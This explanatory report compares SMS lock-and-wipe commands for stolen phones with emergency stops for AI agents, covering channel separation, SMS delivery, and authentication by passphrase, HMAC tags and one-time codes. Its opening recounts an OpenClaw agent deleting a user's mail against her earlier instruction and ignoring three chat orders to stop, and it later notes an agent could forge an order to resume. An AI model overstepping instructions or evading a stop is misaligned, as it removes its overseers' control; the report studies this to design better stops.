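# Stopping AI agents by text message: what remote lock and wipe on stolen phones shows

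## What a remote stop by text message is

Some anti-theft tools let the owner of a stolen phone lock or erase it by texting it a secret. The command travels over SMS, the phone network's text-message service, so it can arrive even when the phone has no internet connection. An AI agent, a system that acts through tools and accounts with little step-by-step supervision, may also need to be stopped from a distance. Remote phone locks are an older attempt to solve a similar problem, and researchers have documented how some of them fail.

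In February 2026 Summer Yue's AI agent began deleting her email. Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, and the agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that sends emails and manages calendars for its user. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, in a post that had close to 10 million views by the time Ahmed reported on it in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026). She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

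Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's explanation and described her screenshot of the chat. Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which agent software condenses the earlier conversation because the model can take in only so much text at once. Her instruction to wait was missing from the condensed version. At 6:00 in the evening she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. The agent stopped when Yue killed its processes on the machine itself, a Mac mini, according to Tom's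 Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*.

It is less clear how much mail Yue lost. Kate Crawford, a research professor quoted by Ahmed, spoke of an entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) uses the more cautious phrase "attempted to delete". Both accounts rely on Yue's own posts. The amount matters little here, because in every version three orders to stop appeared in the chat and the agent kept working.

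### In-band and out-of-band channels

Yue's orders to stop went through the same channel as her orders to work. Engineers call such a channel in-band, because the commands that control a system share it with the system's ordinary traffic. An out-of-band channel is a separate one for the commands. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *SC 37*, which carries the text of a US government security standard, gives some examples: direct access to a machine without any network, a network path physically separate from the one that carries daily traffic, and the postal service. By that list, the Mac mini's keyboard was an out-of-band channel, but Yue had to be in the room to use it.

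An in-band stop can fail in more than one place, and OpenClaw's documentation helps narrow down where this one failed. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, certain phrases abort a running task if the user sends them as a message on their own. By default, anything else the user types during a run goes to the model as guidance the next time it can take in new text. A listed phrase therefore triggers an abort regardless of how the model would interpret it, while the effect of any other message depends on how the model interprets it alongside the task it is already working on.

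All three of Yue's orders are on the list of stop phrases today, but at least two seem not to have been there when she sent them. The incident record is dated 23 February, and the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. That release also makes the software accept exclamation marks after a phrase. The notes do not mention Yue, so the link is an inference, but most likely the agent treated her orders as conversation rather than as commands.

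Adding phrases fixes that fault, but the stop is still in-band, so it depends on the chat service and on the program that connects the chat to the agent. To stop processes that the agent has started in the background, OpenClaw advises the user to ask the agent to run a kill command, so stopping them also depends on the agent itself.

Separation comes in degrees, too. The NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020), the US signals-intelligence agency's guidance for people who run networks, counts both a physically separate network and a virtual tunnel over the same physical connections as everyday traffic as out-of-band. A tunnel can keep a compromised user device away from the management commands, but cutting the shared cable disconnects both paths. The standard states that a compromise of the in-band channel will not affect the out-of-band one, which can hold only to the extent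 that the two share nothing. A text message to a stolen phone is partly separate. It does not need the phone's internet connection or any of the accounts the thief may have got into, but it does need the phone's battery, radio and operating system, which are in the thief's hands.

### How a text message reaches a phone

3GPP, the body that writes the specifications for mobile networks, sets out the rules for SMS in a technical standard, *TS 23.040*. A message holds up to 140 bytes, enough for a short command and a password.

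The sender's phone submits the message to a service centre rather than directly to the recipient's phone. The service centre is a machine that stores and forwards messages, usually run by or for the sender's carrier. The routing clause given in itecspec's *Service Centre and PLMN interconnection* describes the remaining steps. The service centre passes the message to a gateway, which checks a register of subscribers kept by the recipient's carrier to find which part of the network is currently serving the recipient. The gateway sends the message to the switch there, through other carriers' networks if necessary, and the switch sends it by radio to the phone.

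The register records subscriptions, and each subscription is held on a SIM, the card or embedded chip that ties a phone number to a device. A text message is therefore addressed to a number rather than a device, and the network delivers it to whichever phone currently holds the SIM for that number. Most people never notice the distinction because their number stays with their phone.

An owner whose phone is missing can send the command from a friend's phone, without knowing where her own phone is or how it is connected. But the network is designed to deliver texts to a phone number, so the command can miss the stolen phone even when the network works correctly. If a thief takes out the SIM, a message to the owner's number no longer reaches the phone. If a criminal persuades the carrier to move the number to another SIM (a SIM swap), the owner's texts go to the criminal.

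The service centre also allows a text message, unlike a phone call, to be delivered later if the recipient's phone is off or out of range. The centre normally keeps the message, and the register records that one is waiting. When the phone reconnects, the register alerts the centre, which tries again. The sender can set a validity period, after which the centre need no longer keep the message. A lock command sent to a switched-off phone may therefore take effect hours later, which is what the owner of a stolen phone would want but is of little use to someone trying to stop an agent that is deleting her mail.

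A sender may get a delivery report. Under 3GPP's definitions, a report issued by the service centre confirms only that the centre has the message, and one issued by the phone confirms only that the phone has it. Neither confirms that a person read the text, let alone that a program on the phone acted on it.

None of these systems was designed for emergency commands. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns organisations in *Protecting SMS messages used in critical business processes* that SMS was never meant for high-risk content, even though many of them use it to send login codes.

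### The secret, the lock and the wipe

Anyone who knows a phone's number can text it the word "lock", so anti-theft software needs evidence that a command comes from the owner. The simplest evidence is a shared secret, such as a password, PIN or key, which the owner chooses while she still has the phone. Later she texts the command together with the secret, and the software acts only if the secret matches the one it has stored.

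After receiving the message, the phone usually either locks or wipes itself. A remote lock blocks use of the device and can be undone, typically with a code the owner knows. A remote wipe erases the device's data, usually irreversibly. If the owner finds her phone under the sofa an hour later, she can undo a lock in a minute, but a wipe will have erased every photograph she had not copied elsewhere.

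A similar distinction applies to agents. A stop command, a message ordering an agent to pause or shut down, may let the agent resume its work later, or it may end the process and lose whatever was in progress. The parallel with wiping is loose, though. Wiping a phone destroys the owner's data to keep it from a thief, whereas shutting down an agent protects things outside the agent, such as an inbox or a bank account. It doesn't bring back anything the agent has already deleted or sent.

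### False stops and missed stops

A remote stop can fail in two ways. In a false stop, the device locks, wipes itself or shuts down when the owner did not want it to, as when a stranger guesses a PIN and locks someone else's phone. In a missed stop, the owner gives the command but it does not take effect, which happened three times in Yue's case.

Reducing one error often increases the other, because the receiving software has to accept or reject commands on imperfect evidence. Its designers can permit a short PIN that the owner will remember in a panic, or accept the command from several friends' numbers as well as her own. Either choice saves some genuine commands that would otherwise have failed, but also gives an impostor a better chance. A stricter requirement, such as a long random password, stops strangers but also locks out an owner who wrote the password down in a notes app on the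 stolen phone.

OpenClaw's stop phrases show the same tension even without an attacker. The February release widened the list but kept what its notes call "strict standalone matching", which means the phrase has to be the whole message. This prevents a message like "stop archiving the newsletters and do the invoices first" from halting the agent when the user only wants to redirect it. But "stop, you're deleting my mail" doesn't match a listed phrase either, so it goes to the model as guidance.

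Whether to obey a command depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Let p be the probability that the command comes from the owner, F the harm from a false stop and M the harm from a missed one. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F from obeying and p × M from ignoring the command, so obeying is better when p is greater than F / (F + M). As an invented example, if missing a genuine lock command would be nine times as bad as locking the phone by mistake, the phone should lock on any message with more than a 10% chance of being genuine. If a mistaken wipe would be nine times as bad as a missed one, as might be fair when the data has no backup, the threshold is 90%. A single threshold for both commands would be too high for the lock or too low for the wipe.

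The trade-off applies when designers only move the threshold and leave the evidence unchanged. A secret that the owner remembers easily and nobody else can guess reduces both errors at once, and so does software that reads commands more accurately.

For agents, F can be large. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in worse order than if it had finished. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that a shutdown with broader effects may do more collateral damage, and that cutting power to a data centre is very different from cutting power to one chip. It compares kill switches to the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous.

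### Text messages and today's agents

Products for stopping agents already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one, the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft. No agent product appears to rely on a text message as its separate emergency stop, so this report uses the SMS lock only as a comparison.

Some agents do accept text messages. OpenClaw's *SMS* describes an official add-on that lets users with approved phone numbers text the agent and get replies. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, supports SMS among more than twenty chat services. Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway* describes a "/stop" command that cancels the agent's current work, whereas an ordinary message only redirects it. A Hermes user could presumably stop the agent by texting that command while away from their computer.

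A stop sent by text message would still be in-band. In Hermes, a single background program connects the agent to every chat service, including SMS, so if that program hangs, text messages fail along with the other channels. The agent also has no SIM. Both products rent a number from Twilio, a company that connects phone numbers to software. The phone network carries a text only as far as Twilio, which forwards it over the internet to the computer running the agent's gateway. If that computer is offline, or its owner has mistyped one web address in the settings, the command never arrives.

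An owner who texts her agent the single word "stop" may also unsubscribe from its replies, including the one that would have told her whether it had stopped. American rules for texts sent by software require the sender to honour standard opt-out words, and "stop" is the usual one. *SMS Setup (Twilio)*, Nous Research's setup guide for Hermes, also warns that SMS has no built-in encryption and recommends Signal or Telegram for anything sensitive.

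## How an SMS lock-and-wipe command works

In 2012 Android had no built-in way to find or lock a lost phone, so owners installed security apps. *Install an Anti-theft security tool on your Android phone* (2012), a guide from Hong Kong's computer emergency response team (HKCERT), sorts these apps by how they received commands. Some needed an internet connection and an account with the vendor, while others checked incoming text messages for a command. Avast's app supported both methods.

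Remote Privacy Protection, a feature for Mozilla's phone operating system Firefox OS, works by text message. In *Because we care*, Piekarska and Strohmeier (2015) describe it as part of a "Privacy Dashboard" that they built with colleagues in Berlin for people with little technical knowledge. Mozilla no longer works on Firefox OS. The feature's developers argued over its design in Mozilla's public bug tracker, and those arguments explain much that the paper leaves out.

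### From passphrase to locked phone

The owner sets up the feature while she still has the phone. She chooses a passphrase of up to 100 characters, which will later identify her and also keeps other people out of the feature's settings. Then she switches on the commands she wants to be able to send.

The passphrase can contain only letters and digits. When a user complained about this in genma's *[Privacy Panel] [Remote protection] Special characters are not allowed in passphrase*, the developers replied that the whole command has to fit into a text message, which holds 140 bytes. The longest command is 111 characters, so it fits at one byte per character, but it would take 222 bytes at the two bytes per character that many non-Latin characters need.

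When the phone goes missing, the owner texts her own number from a borrowed phone or a website. The message is the keyword "rpp", a command and the passphrase, separated by spaces. If her passphrase were "harbour41", she would text `rpp lock harbour41`.

On the missing phone, a program inspects every incoming text. If a message starts with the keyword, the program checks the command and compares the passphrase with the one the owner set. If both are right, the phone acts:

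- "Lock" turns on a lock screen that asks for the passphrase.
- "Ring" locks the phone and sounds the ringer at full volume.
- "Locate" locks the phone and sends back its position. The phone still responds to further "locate" commands, so the owner can follow it if it moves.

The phone does not reply if the owner mistypes the passphrase. An early version replied to every text that began with the keyword, and reviewers objected in wmathanaraj's *SMS Handler should not respond to every kind of message* because each reply cost the phone's owner money and a stranger could trigger replies in bulk. The developers offered a limit of three replies an hour, but one reviewer pointed out that this could still cost 90 cents an hour at Australian prices. Mozilla's interface designers had wanted the replies so that an owner who kept getting the passphrase wrong wouldn't think the feature was broken, but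 they agreed to have the phone reply only to a correct passphrase.

Once the owner has recovered and unlocked the phone, the software discards the passphrase and requires the owner to set a different one. The old passphrase is still in a message on the borrowed phone, whose owner could send it again. The reset must happen automatically, according to marta's *[RPP] remove the password from the DB*, because people would forget to do it themselves.

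People also forget passphrases. An owner could reset his with the phone's passcode or SIM PIN, but only if he had already turned that option on. Otherwise "he is out of luck", as marta wrote in *[RPP] Main panel*, and would have to restore the phone to its factory settings.

### Why the design has no account and no sender's app

Before building anything, the researchers held a focus group with 24 smartphone users who had no specialist knowledge. iPhones and Android phones required an account at first use, and people had doubts about tying their device to an online identity to track it. One participant's remark that trust "is something that is earned, not enforced" encouraged the researchers to do without an account. In *DT intensifies commitment to Firefox OS with new devices*, Deutsche Telekom advertised the absence of an account requirement as a difference from similar products.

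The sender needs no special app, because someone who has just lost her phone has to use whatever phone is nearby. This rules out most ways of protecting the message. Encryption needs software at both ends, and one-time passwords would need an authenticator app that the owner had already set up on a second phone. So the passphrase is sent as readable text, and the stolen phone may display it to the thief.

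Mozilla's security reviewers disliked this. In wmathanaraj's *SMS involves inherent security risks*, one called it a shame that the owner and the phone shared a password that could have served as an encryption key, but a borrowed phone had no way to encrypt with it. Another didn't see why Mozilla was building a less secure tool when Find My Device already did the same job, though it required a Firefox account. He asked that Mozilla at least explain the difference to users. The team postponed the explanation to a later version, and the request was still open when Mozilla gave up Firefox OS.

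*A Model for Remote Access and Protection of Smartphones* (Kuppusamy, Senthilraja and Aghila, 2012) describes an earlier design that encrypts messages when both phones have its app and uses plain text when the sender has an ordinary phone. The encryption therefore helps only an owner whose friend has the app. The design also separates the login from the commands. The first message contains a word chosen by the owner and a PIN, and it locks the phone. The phone then accepts further commands from the same number without the PIN, including one that erases everything. The PIN is sent once instead of with every command, but the phone then relies on the sender's number to verify later commands.

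### What happened to the wipe command

Piekarska and Strohmeier list wipe among the commands an owner can enable, but the message format they print accepts only lock, ring and locate, and they describe what the phone does only for those three.

The developers wrote a wipe command, according to marta's *[RPP] report the location back with SMS, trigger remote wipe* in the bug tracker. In a later report, wmathanaraj's *The regex for the commands allows injection of characters prior to rpp*, a reviewer asked them to delete the word "wipe" from the list of accepted commands because they had left the function out. Wagner's *Privacy by Default and Beyond*, a slide deck from Deutsche Telekom, says they left it out because there was no backup function. The Dashboard was supposed to have one, but the release didn't include it.

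This decision seems right for inexperienced users, since anyone who learned the passphrase could have erased everything with one text. But it disadvantages an owner who will never get her phone back. She can lock it, but she has to trust the lock to protect her data for as long as the thief keeps trying.

### What the user study tested

In a laboratory study, the researchers gave each of 26 people an Alcatel phone running Firefox OS. Participants learned the Dashboard's features, used them to carry out tasks and rated them on a seven-point scale. The median ratings for ease of learning, satisfaction with the tasks and overall satisfaction were all above 6, but these ratings cover four features, and the text commands were only one of them.

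This was a test of usability, not security, and nobody played the thief or tried to guess a passphrase. It also provides little evidence about how well people remember the commands, since participants had just read an illustrated tour of the features, which took them under four minutes on average. An owner whose phone disappears has to recall the keyword, the order of the words and a passphrase she may have chosen a year ago. Despite the high ratings, Piekarska and Strohmeier recommended adding tutorials on how to use the commands.

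Mozilla's testers also found that phones sometimes failed to act on commands. If the owner had closed the Privacy Panel app, the phone treated the next command as an ordinary text and obeyed only the one after it. Marty recorded this in all eight attempts in *Closing Privacy Panel in the Task Manager prevents first received RPP feature*, and developers eventually fixed it. In Marty's *RPP Locate function will not send any return message*, a phone without a data connection neither locked nor replied when it received a "locate" command, in six out of six attempts. This was a serious failure because the main attraction of a text message is that it works without the internet, and a tester could still reproduce the fault after the first attempted fix.

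It is unclear how many customers ever had the feature. Wagner's slides place it in version 2.1 of Firefox OS, but Marty's reports say that version lacked it, and Mozilla's *PrivacyPanel* page says the company would not commit to including it in version 2.2.

### Other ways to arrange the message

Android security apps combined the same elements in different ways, and Comodo's version is the simplest. According to Comodo's *Locking Your Device Remotely*, the owner locks her phone by texting a command and her password from another phone. Comodo's *Wiping Data From Your Device Remotely* gives the same format for erasing data, a feature that stays off until the owner enables it.

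Doctor Web's *SMS commands*, the manual for the Dr.Web app, describes a second method. The owner can register trusted phone numbers, her own or a friend's, and the device accepts commands from them without a password. Doctor Web recommends this method because a thief who sees the password in a text can use it to unlock the phone. But the owner has to register the numbers beforehand, and then has to reach a friend whose number she registered. The method also assumes that the sender's number is genuine, and criminals can forge one.

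Bitdefender's app used both a PIN and a trusted number. The owner put the PIN in the message, in a format given in a reply on the company's forum. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives found that a text could wipe the phone only if it came from the single trusted number the owner had registered.

One current example is FMD, a free open-source app. According to F-Droid's *Find My Device(FMD)*, the developer wrote the app after losing a phone that couldn't be traced because it had no Google services. FMD accepts commands from approved numbers, or from any other number if the sender supplies a PIN. Deleting data also requires a password, according to FMD's documentation.

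| Product | Text that locks the phone | Who can lock it | Wiping by text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox OS | `rpp lock [passphrase]` | Anyone with the passphrase | Left out | History |
| Comodo | `lock#[password]` | Anyone with the password | Same password; off by default | In HKCERT's 2012 list; manual covers version 1.0 |
| Dr.Web | `#LOCK#[password]#` | Anyone with the password, or a trusted number without it | Same as locking | Current, but only from the vendor's website |
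| Bitdefender | `bd-[PIN] lock` | Anyone with the PIN | Only from the trusted number | History |
| FMD | `fmd [PIN] lock` | Anyone with the PIN, or an approved number without it | Needs a password | Current |

Bitdefender and FMD require more evidence for a wipe than for a lock. Comodo disables the wipe command by default, which protects owners who never wanted it, but once an owner enables it, the same password locks and erases the phone. Dr.Web treats the two commands the same way.

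### Why many apps dropped text commands

Many of these commands disappeared because of a rule in Google's app store. To spot a command, an app has to read every text the phone receives, and malicious apps had abused that access. Google therefore restricted it largely to the phone's default texting app.

The Slovak security company ESET (2018) protested that 75% of its anti-theft users had chosen text commands. It argued that a thief who knows most anti-theft systems need the internet can disconnect the phone. Google refused to make an exception. The restrictions took effect on 9 January 2019, according to ESET's *SMS services removal*, and the Google Play version of the app lost its text commands and trusted contacts. Avast's *New guidelines from the Google Play Developer Policy Center* reports a similar loss, and a Bitdefender forum reply says that its SMS option is gone too. Dr.Web still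 offers text commands, but only in the version users download from its own site.

### Google's Remote Lock

Google's *Protect your personal data against theft* describes the company's own tool for locking a lost Android phone over the internet. The owner opens a web page on any device, enters her phone number and completes a reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. The phone's screen then locks, and only her usual PIN, pattern or password will unlock it. If the phone is offline, it locks when it reconnects. She must have turned the feature on beforehand, with a verified number, and the phone needs an active SIM.

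Like the Firefox OS design, Remote Lock lets the owner lock the phone from a borrowed device without signing in. When the tool first appeared, the technology news site Android Authority explained that it was meant for people who can't remember their Google password. The site also warned that other people could use it to annoy the owner, because it required only a phone number.

Google's fix was an optional security question. Android Authority's *Google shares its fix for Remote Lock's biggest flaw* (2025) reported the plan in May 2025, and Google's *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* (2026) announced in January 2026 that the question was being added to the tool. Phone numbers are rarely secret, and if an owner hasn't set a question, anyone who knows the number can still lock the phone by completing a reCAPTCHA.

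A prank lock does little harm, because the victim can unlock her phone in the usual way and Google allows only two remote locks in 24 hours. That limit also applies to the real owner. Anyone who wants to erase the phone has to sign in to Find Hub, Google's service for finding lost devices. Signing in is much better evidence of ownership than knowing the phone's number, but attackers with stolen account passwords have used Find Hub to wipe their victims' phones.

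A thief can still block Remote Lock by keeping the phone offline, which is the weakness ESET complained about. Google addresses this with a separate feature, Offline Device Lock. If the phone loses its internet connection while unlocked, the feature locks the screen after a short period of use, without a command from anyone.

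## How the phone checks who sent the command

An owner who texts her password to a stolen phone may reveal it to whoever is holding the phone, because the message could appear on the screen. Most of the commands described so far have this weakness, even though the password is supposed to show that the owner sent them.

### The password on the thief's screen

When Piekarska and Strohmeier designed the Firefox OS feature, they assumed that the command would appear on the stolen phone. Most phones could receive a text without showing it, but none did so by default. The text would at least alert the thief that someone was trying to control the phone. They also decided against letting the owner set a new passphrase by text, since the thief could read that too.

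The thief could still read the existing passphrase, because the text that triggers the "lock" command contains it. The command turns on a screen that asks for that same passphrase. A random passphrase of 100 characters is practically impossible to guess, but the thief could copy it from the text.

With encryption, the thief would have seen only random characters, and revealing a one-time password does no harm once the phone has accepted it. But both need software that a borrowed phone wouldn't have. Piekarska and Strohmeier wrote that they were working on a solution but that it was too early to discuss it.

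The software forces a change of passphrase after recovery, which makes copies of the old one useless. But it compares the new passphrase only with the previous one, so the owner can alternate between two. The forced change also doesn't help while the phone is missing, when the thief can read the message. The reset begins when someone enters the correct passphrase, and the software can't verify that this person is the owner.

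Hiding messages on the lock screen helps a little. Android has a setting for this, and Google warns that strangers could use information in notifications to get at the owner's data. But the setting only helps while the screen is locked, and a phone snatched from someone's hand may well be unlocked.

Doctor Web still offers commands that include a password in the text message. People would want to lock a device by text almost only when it is lost or stolen, but in its manual the company advises against sending these commands in those cases.

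### Ten antivirus apps

Simon and Anderson, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, examined these checks in *Security Analysis of Consumer-Grade Anti-Theft Solutions*, published in 2015. They studied the ten most-downloaded antivirus apps for Android, all of which could lock and wipe a phone remotely. Google Play listed between 100 million and 500 million downloads for each of the top two. Simon and Anderson downloaded the apps between November 2013 and April 2014, reviewed the code and confirmed their findings by running the apps. They then reported the faults to the developers.

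Nine of the ten apps let the owner log in to a website to send commands, while Dr.Web relied on text messages. Most of the password findings therefore concern websites, but text commands have the same problem, because the owner has to remember a password she may not have used for a year.

All ten apps accepted short passwords, with minimum lengths ranging from four characters for Dr.Web to eight for Kaspersky. Only Kaspersky required a mix of capitals, lower-case letters and digits. Four apps did not allow special characters. Avast allowed them but apparently ignored some. Simon and Anderson set an Avast password ending in a string of symbols and could then log in without typing the last several.

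The researchers suspected that developers would find it hard to require stronger passwords. People rarely open an anti-theft app, so they forget complicated passwords, and capitals and symbols are awkward to type on a phone. The developers who replied accepted the findings and said usable authentication is difficult.

Short passwords make it more important to limit guessing. Only McAfee, Norton and Lookout limited guesses online, and Norton's lockout period didn't work when the researchers tested it. Other companies added limits to their websites after the study, although many still had none inside the app. Simon and Anderson warned that an attacker who guesses slowly may still succeed, and that a limit can lock out the owner.

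By default, Dr.Web accepted commands from trusted numbers without a password. A thief who knew one of these numbers could forge it as the sender of a text and unlock the phone. Simon and Anderson described this as a targeted attack, which seems fair because a pickpocket is unlikely to know whose number a stranger has registered, though a former partner or a colleague might.

The researchers had not heard back from developers about this finding when they published. According to Doctor Web's current manual, one command unlocks the phone and sets a new password, and it works only from a trusted number. This can help an owner who has forgotten her password, but someone who forges a trusted number could also take over the phone without knowing the old password.

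ESET's parental-control app also used registered numbers. A parent could text a coded message from one of these numbers, and the child's phone would reply with its location. Just under 30% of parents had set this up by late 2018. A weak check on the sender of such a command puts the child's privacy at risk, which is a different harm from a false stop.

The study describes apps from more than a decade ago, and many of these features no longer exist. After Google restricted access to text messages, AVG, one of the ten apps, replaced its text commands with a web account that works only when the phone is online. Avast, which publishes the app, says the update switched off anti-theft protection for owners who hadn't linked an account.

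Other companies have discontinued their anti-theft tools for Android. Norton's *End-of-availability of Anti-Theft, Contacts Backup and LinkGuard features* announced the end of its tool in about 2019, and Trend Micro's *Lost Device Protection for Android Ends Support After October 2025* did the same more recently. Avast and Avira have also removed theirs. All four suggest Google's own service as a replacement, and Avira says Google's tool works better because it is part of the system. Simon and Anderson had similarly argued in 2015 that only phone vendors could make these protections reliable.

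With Google's tools, the owner types her security answer or account password into a web page, so the stolen phone has no text message to display. The evidence that the owner sent the command can still be weak. Google turns on Remote Lock by default on new phones in Brazil, and an owner who has never opened the settings presumably hasn't chosen a security question, so a stranger could lock her phone.

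### Message authentication codes

The owner can show that a text command comes from her without including her secret key in it. The standard method is to attach a message authentication code, a short tag that her device computes from the message and the key. The phone has the same key, so it computes the tag too and compares the two. If they match, the message came from someone who has the key, and nobody has altered it since.

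Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, described a common way to compute the tag. Their method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a string of bits of fixed length. A good hash function is practically impossible to reverse, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different result. HMAC applies the function twice:

tag = H(K₂ + H(K₁ + message))

Here H is the hash function and the plus sign means "followed by". K₁ and K₂ are the secret key combined with two different fixed patterns. The inner hash combines the key with the message. The outer hash is needed because, with some hash functions, someone who knows the hash of a text can work out the hash of a longer text that starts the same way. Without it, an attacker might be able to add words to a genuine command and compute a valid tag for the result.

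The tag does not reveal the key (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024), so a thief can read the whole message without learning how to write another. *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, their draft for the US standards agency NIST, requires a key of at least 128 bits, which is 32 characters in hexadecimal (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). Few people could memorise that. An owner could make a key from a memorable password instead, but a thief with a copy of one message could then test likely passwords on a computer until one produced the right tag.

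### A command that works once

A tag shows who wrote a message but not when. If someone captures a valid lock command and replays it (sends it again) a month later, the tag will still be correct. Passphrases are worse, because anyone who copies one can also use it with a different command.

A counter prevents anyone from replaying an old command. The sender's device numbers each command, and the phone stores the highest number it has accepted. The phone rejects any message whose number isn't higher, so each command works only once.

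The counter doesn't help with a command that arrives late. Suppose the owner texts a wipe command to a phone that is switched off, then finds the phone and turns it on. The phone has never seen that command, so it accepts the number and erases itself. An expiry time prevents this if it has already passed. But if the expiry time is too short, the phone will reject a genuine command that was delayed, so the owner of a stolen phone would probably want to allow days rather than minutes.

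All of this fits easily into one text message, which holds 160 characters of the basic alphabet. Here is an invented example:

`LOCK 7 20261205-1830 9f3a6c01d27be845`

This is command number 7, and it expires at 18:30 on 5 December 2026. The last 16 characters stand for a 64-bit tag, which is made up here rather than calculated from a real key. The whole message is 37 characters long. On receiving it, the phone would do the following:

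1. Compute the tag for `LOCK 7 20261205-1830` with its own copy of the key, and compare the first 64 bits with the tag in the message.
2. Check that 7 is higher than the last number it accepted.
3. Check that the deadline hasn't passed.
4. Store 7 as the highest number so far, and lock the screen.

If someone changed "LOCK" to "WIPE", raised the counter or extended the deadline, the tag would no longer match the message. The check doesn't use the sender's phone number, so forging the number doesn't help an attacker pass it.

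The phone has to keep the correct time, and its record of the counter has to survive a restart. Developers can get the second requirement wrong. Simon and Anderson found, for example, that removing the battery reset Lookout's count of incorrect PINs.

A stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN in one try, and a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance (about 1 in 18 quintillion) of guessing a 64-bit tag. At one text a second, trying every PIN would take less than three hours, and trying every tag would take about 585 billion years. In practice, PINs are easier to guess than this because people choose ones like "1234", which the apps in the Cambridge study accepted.

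Opinions differ on whether 64 bits is long enough. Krawczyk and colleagues recommended at least 80 bits, and at least half the length of the hash. Sönmez Turan and Brandão permit as few as 32 but call for a careful risk analysis below 64. By their calculation, a system that uses 64-bit tags and accepts a forgery risk of 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, has to stop using the key after 2²⁴ failed attempts. That is nearly 17 million, which would take more than six months at one text a second. A stranger would therefore find it hard to shut out the owner by sending wrong commands until the phone had to stop accepting commands.

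Short tags are mainly useful when a person has to type them. When an app writes the message, there is little reason to shorten the tag, because a full 256-bit tag takes 64 characters and brings the example message to 85.

### One-time codes

*HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005) is a standard for codes that people can type. A small device computes an HMAC tag from a key and a counter, then shortens it to six or more digits. Each code works once, and someone who has seen many earlier codes can do no better than guess the next one.

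The standard includes test values that show how the shortening works. The test key is the text "12345678901234567890". With the counter at 1, HMAC gives this result in hexadecimal:

`75a48a19d4cbe100644e8ac1397eea747a2d33ab`

The last character, "b", stands for 11 and gives the starting position. If the pairs of characters are numbered from zero, the four pairs starting at position 11 are `c1397eea`. Setting the first bit to zero gives `41397eea`, which is 1,094,287,082 in decimal. The code is the last six digits, 287082. When the counter moves to 2, the code becomes 359152.

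The two counters can drift apart if the owner generates a code and doesn't send it. The receiver therefore checks the next few codes as well as the one it expects, which makes a guess more likely to succeed. M'Raihi and colleagues estimate the chance of a successful guess as s × v / 10ᵈ, where s is the number of codes the receiver checks, v is the number of attempts and d is the number of digits. If the codes have six digits, the receiver checks ten of them and a guesser gets five attempts, the chance is 1 in 20,000. If the message includes the counter, the receiver needs to check only one code, and the chance falls to 1 in 200,000.

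Longer codes make more difference. M'Raihi and colleagues suggest drawing the characters from a set of 32 letters and digits that leaves out lookalikes, such as the letter O and zero.

| Evidence in the message | Chance that one guess succeeds |
|---|---|
| Random four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 |
| Six-digit code, receiver checks ten | 1 in 100,000 |
| Six-digit code sent with its counter | 1 in 1,000,000 |
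| Eight characters from a set of 32, sent with the counter | About 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 64-bit tag | About 1 in 18 quintillion |

Six-digit codes still need a limit on guessing. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend either a lockout after a set number of failed attempts or a delay that grows with each failed attempt, for example five seconds after the first and ten after the second.

Another drawback for remote locking is that an ordinary HOTP code depends only on the key and the counter, not on the command sent with it. A code that the owner meant for a lock would therefore also be valid for a wipe. The standard allows designers to include other data in the calculation, so they could add the command and the time. In one of its examples, a code is valid for about three minutes on either side of the current time.

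### What the owner has to carry

The owner can memorize a password, but to use tags or one-time codes she needs something she still has after losing her phone, such as an app on a second device or a small code generator. M'Raihi and colleagues designed HOTP to run on cheap hardware, including SIM cards, but a code generator on the stolen phone's SIM would be lost with the phone.

A printed list might suit a phone owner better. During setup, the software could print ten numbered codes for locking and another ten for wiping, so that nobody could use a lock code to erase the phone. If the phone went missing, the owner could text something like `LOCK 3 K7MRW2XP` from a borrowed phone and cross out the third code. The thief couldn't reuse the code even if the message appeared on the stolen phone, because the phone would accept each code only once.

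Such a list would answer most of Piekarska and Strohmeier's objection to one-time passwords, since the sender would need no authenticator app. But it would be less convenient than a passphrase, because the owner would have to keep it away from the phone, and a thief who took her whole bag might get both. She also couldn't add a deadline, because nobody knows in advance when the phone will go missing. It is unclear how many people would still have the list a year later.

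Neither a list nor a tag helps if someone steals the secret it relies on. Anyone with the key can write a valid command with a suitable counter and deadline. M'Raihi and colleagues suggest combining the key with a PIN that the owner types into her code generator. Someone who finds the generator then can't use it without the PIN, and the PIN never appears in the message.

The phone also stores a copy of the key, so a thief may be able to extract it. If each device has its own key, he could use it to forge commands only to the phone he already has. But an AI agent that could read the key on its own computer could forge orders from its owner, such as an order to resume work. A shared key also can't prove to an outsider who wrote a command, because both sides can produce the same tag. A digital signature would avoid both problems, since the receiver can check a signature without being able to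 create one.

However carefully the phone checks the sender, a message can't reach it if it is switched off or has no SIM. Extra checks can also make a genuine command fail, because a panicked owner may mistype a code, lose her list of codes or find her code generator's battery flat.

Using different secrets to lock and unlock the phone would be a simpler change and would prevent much of the harm from a visible password. Google's Remote Lock already does this. An SMS app could let the owner lock her phone with a word she can remember and require a one-time code to wipe it. A thief who read the word on the screen could only use it to lock the phone again.

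## Messages read, delayed or lost on the way

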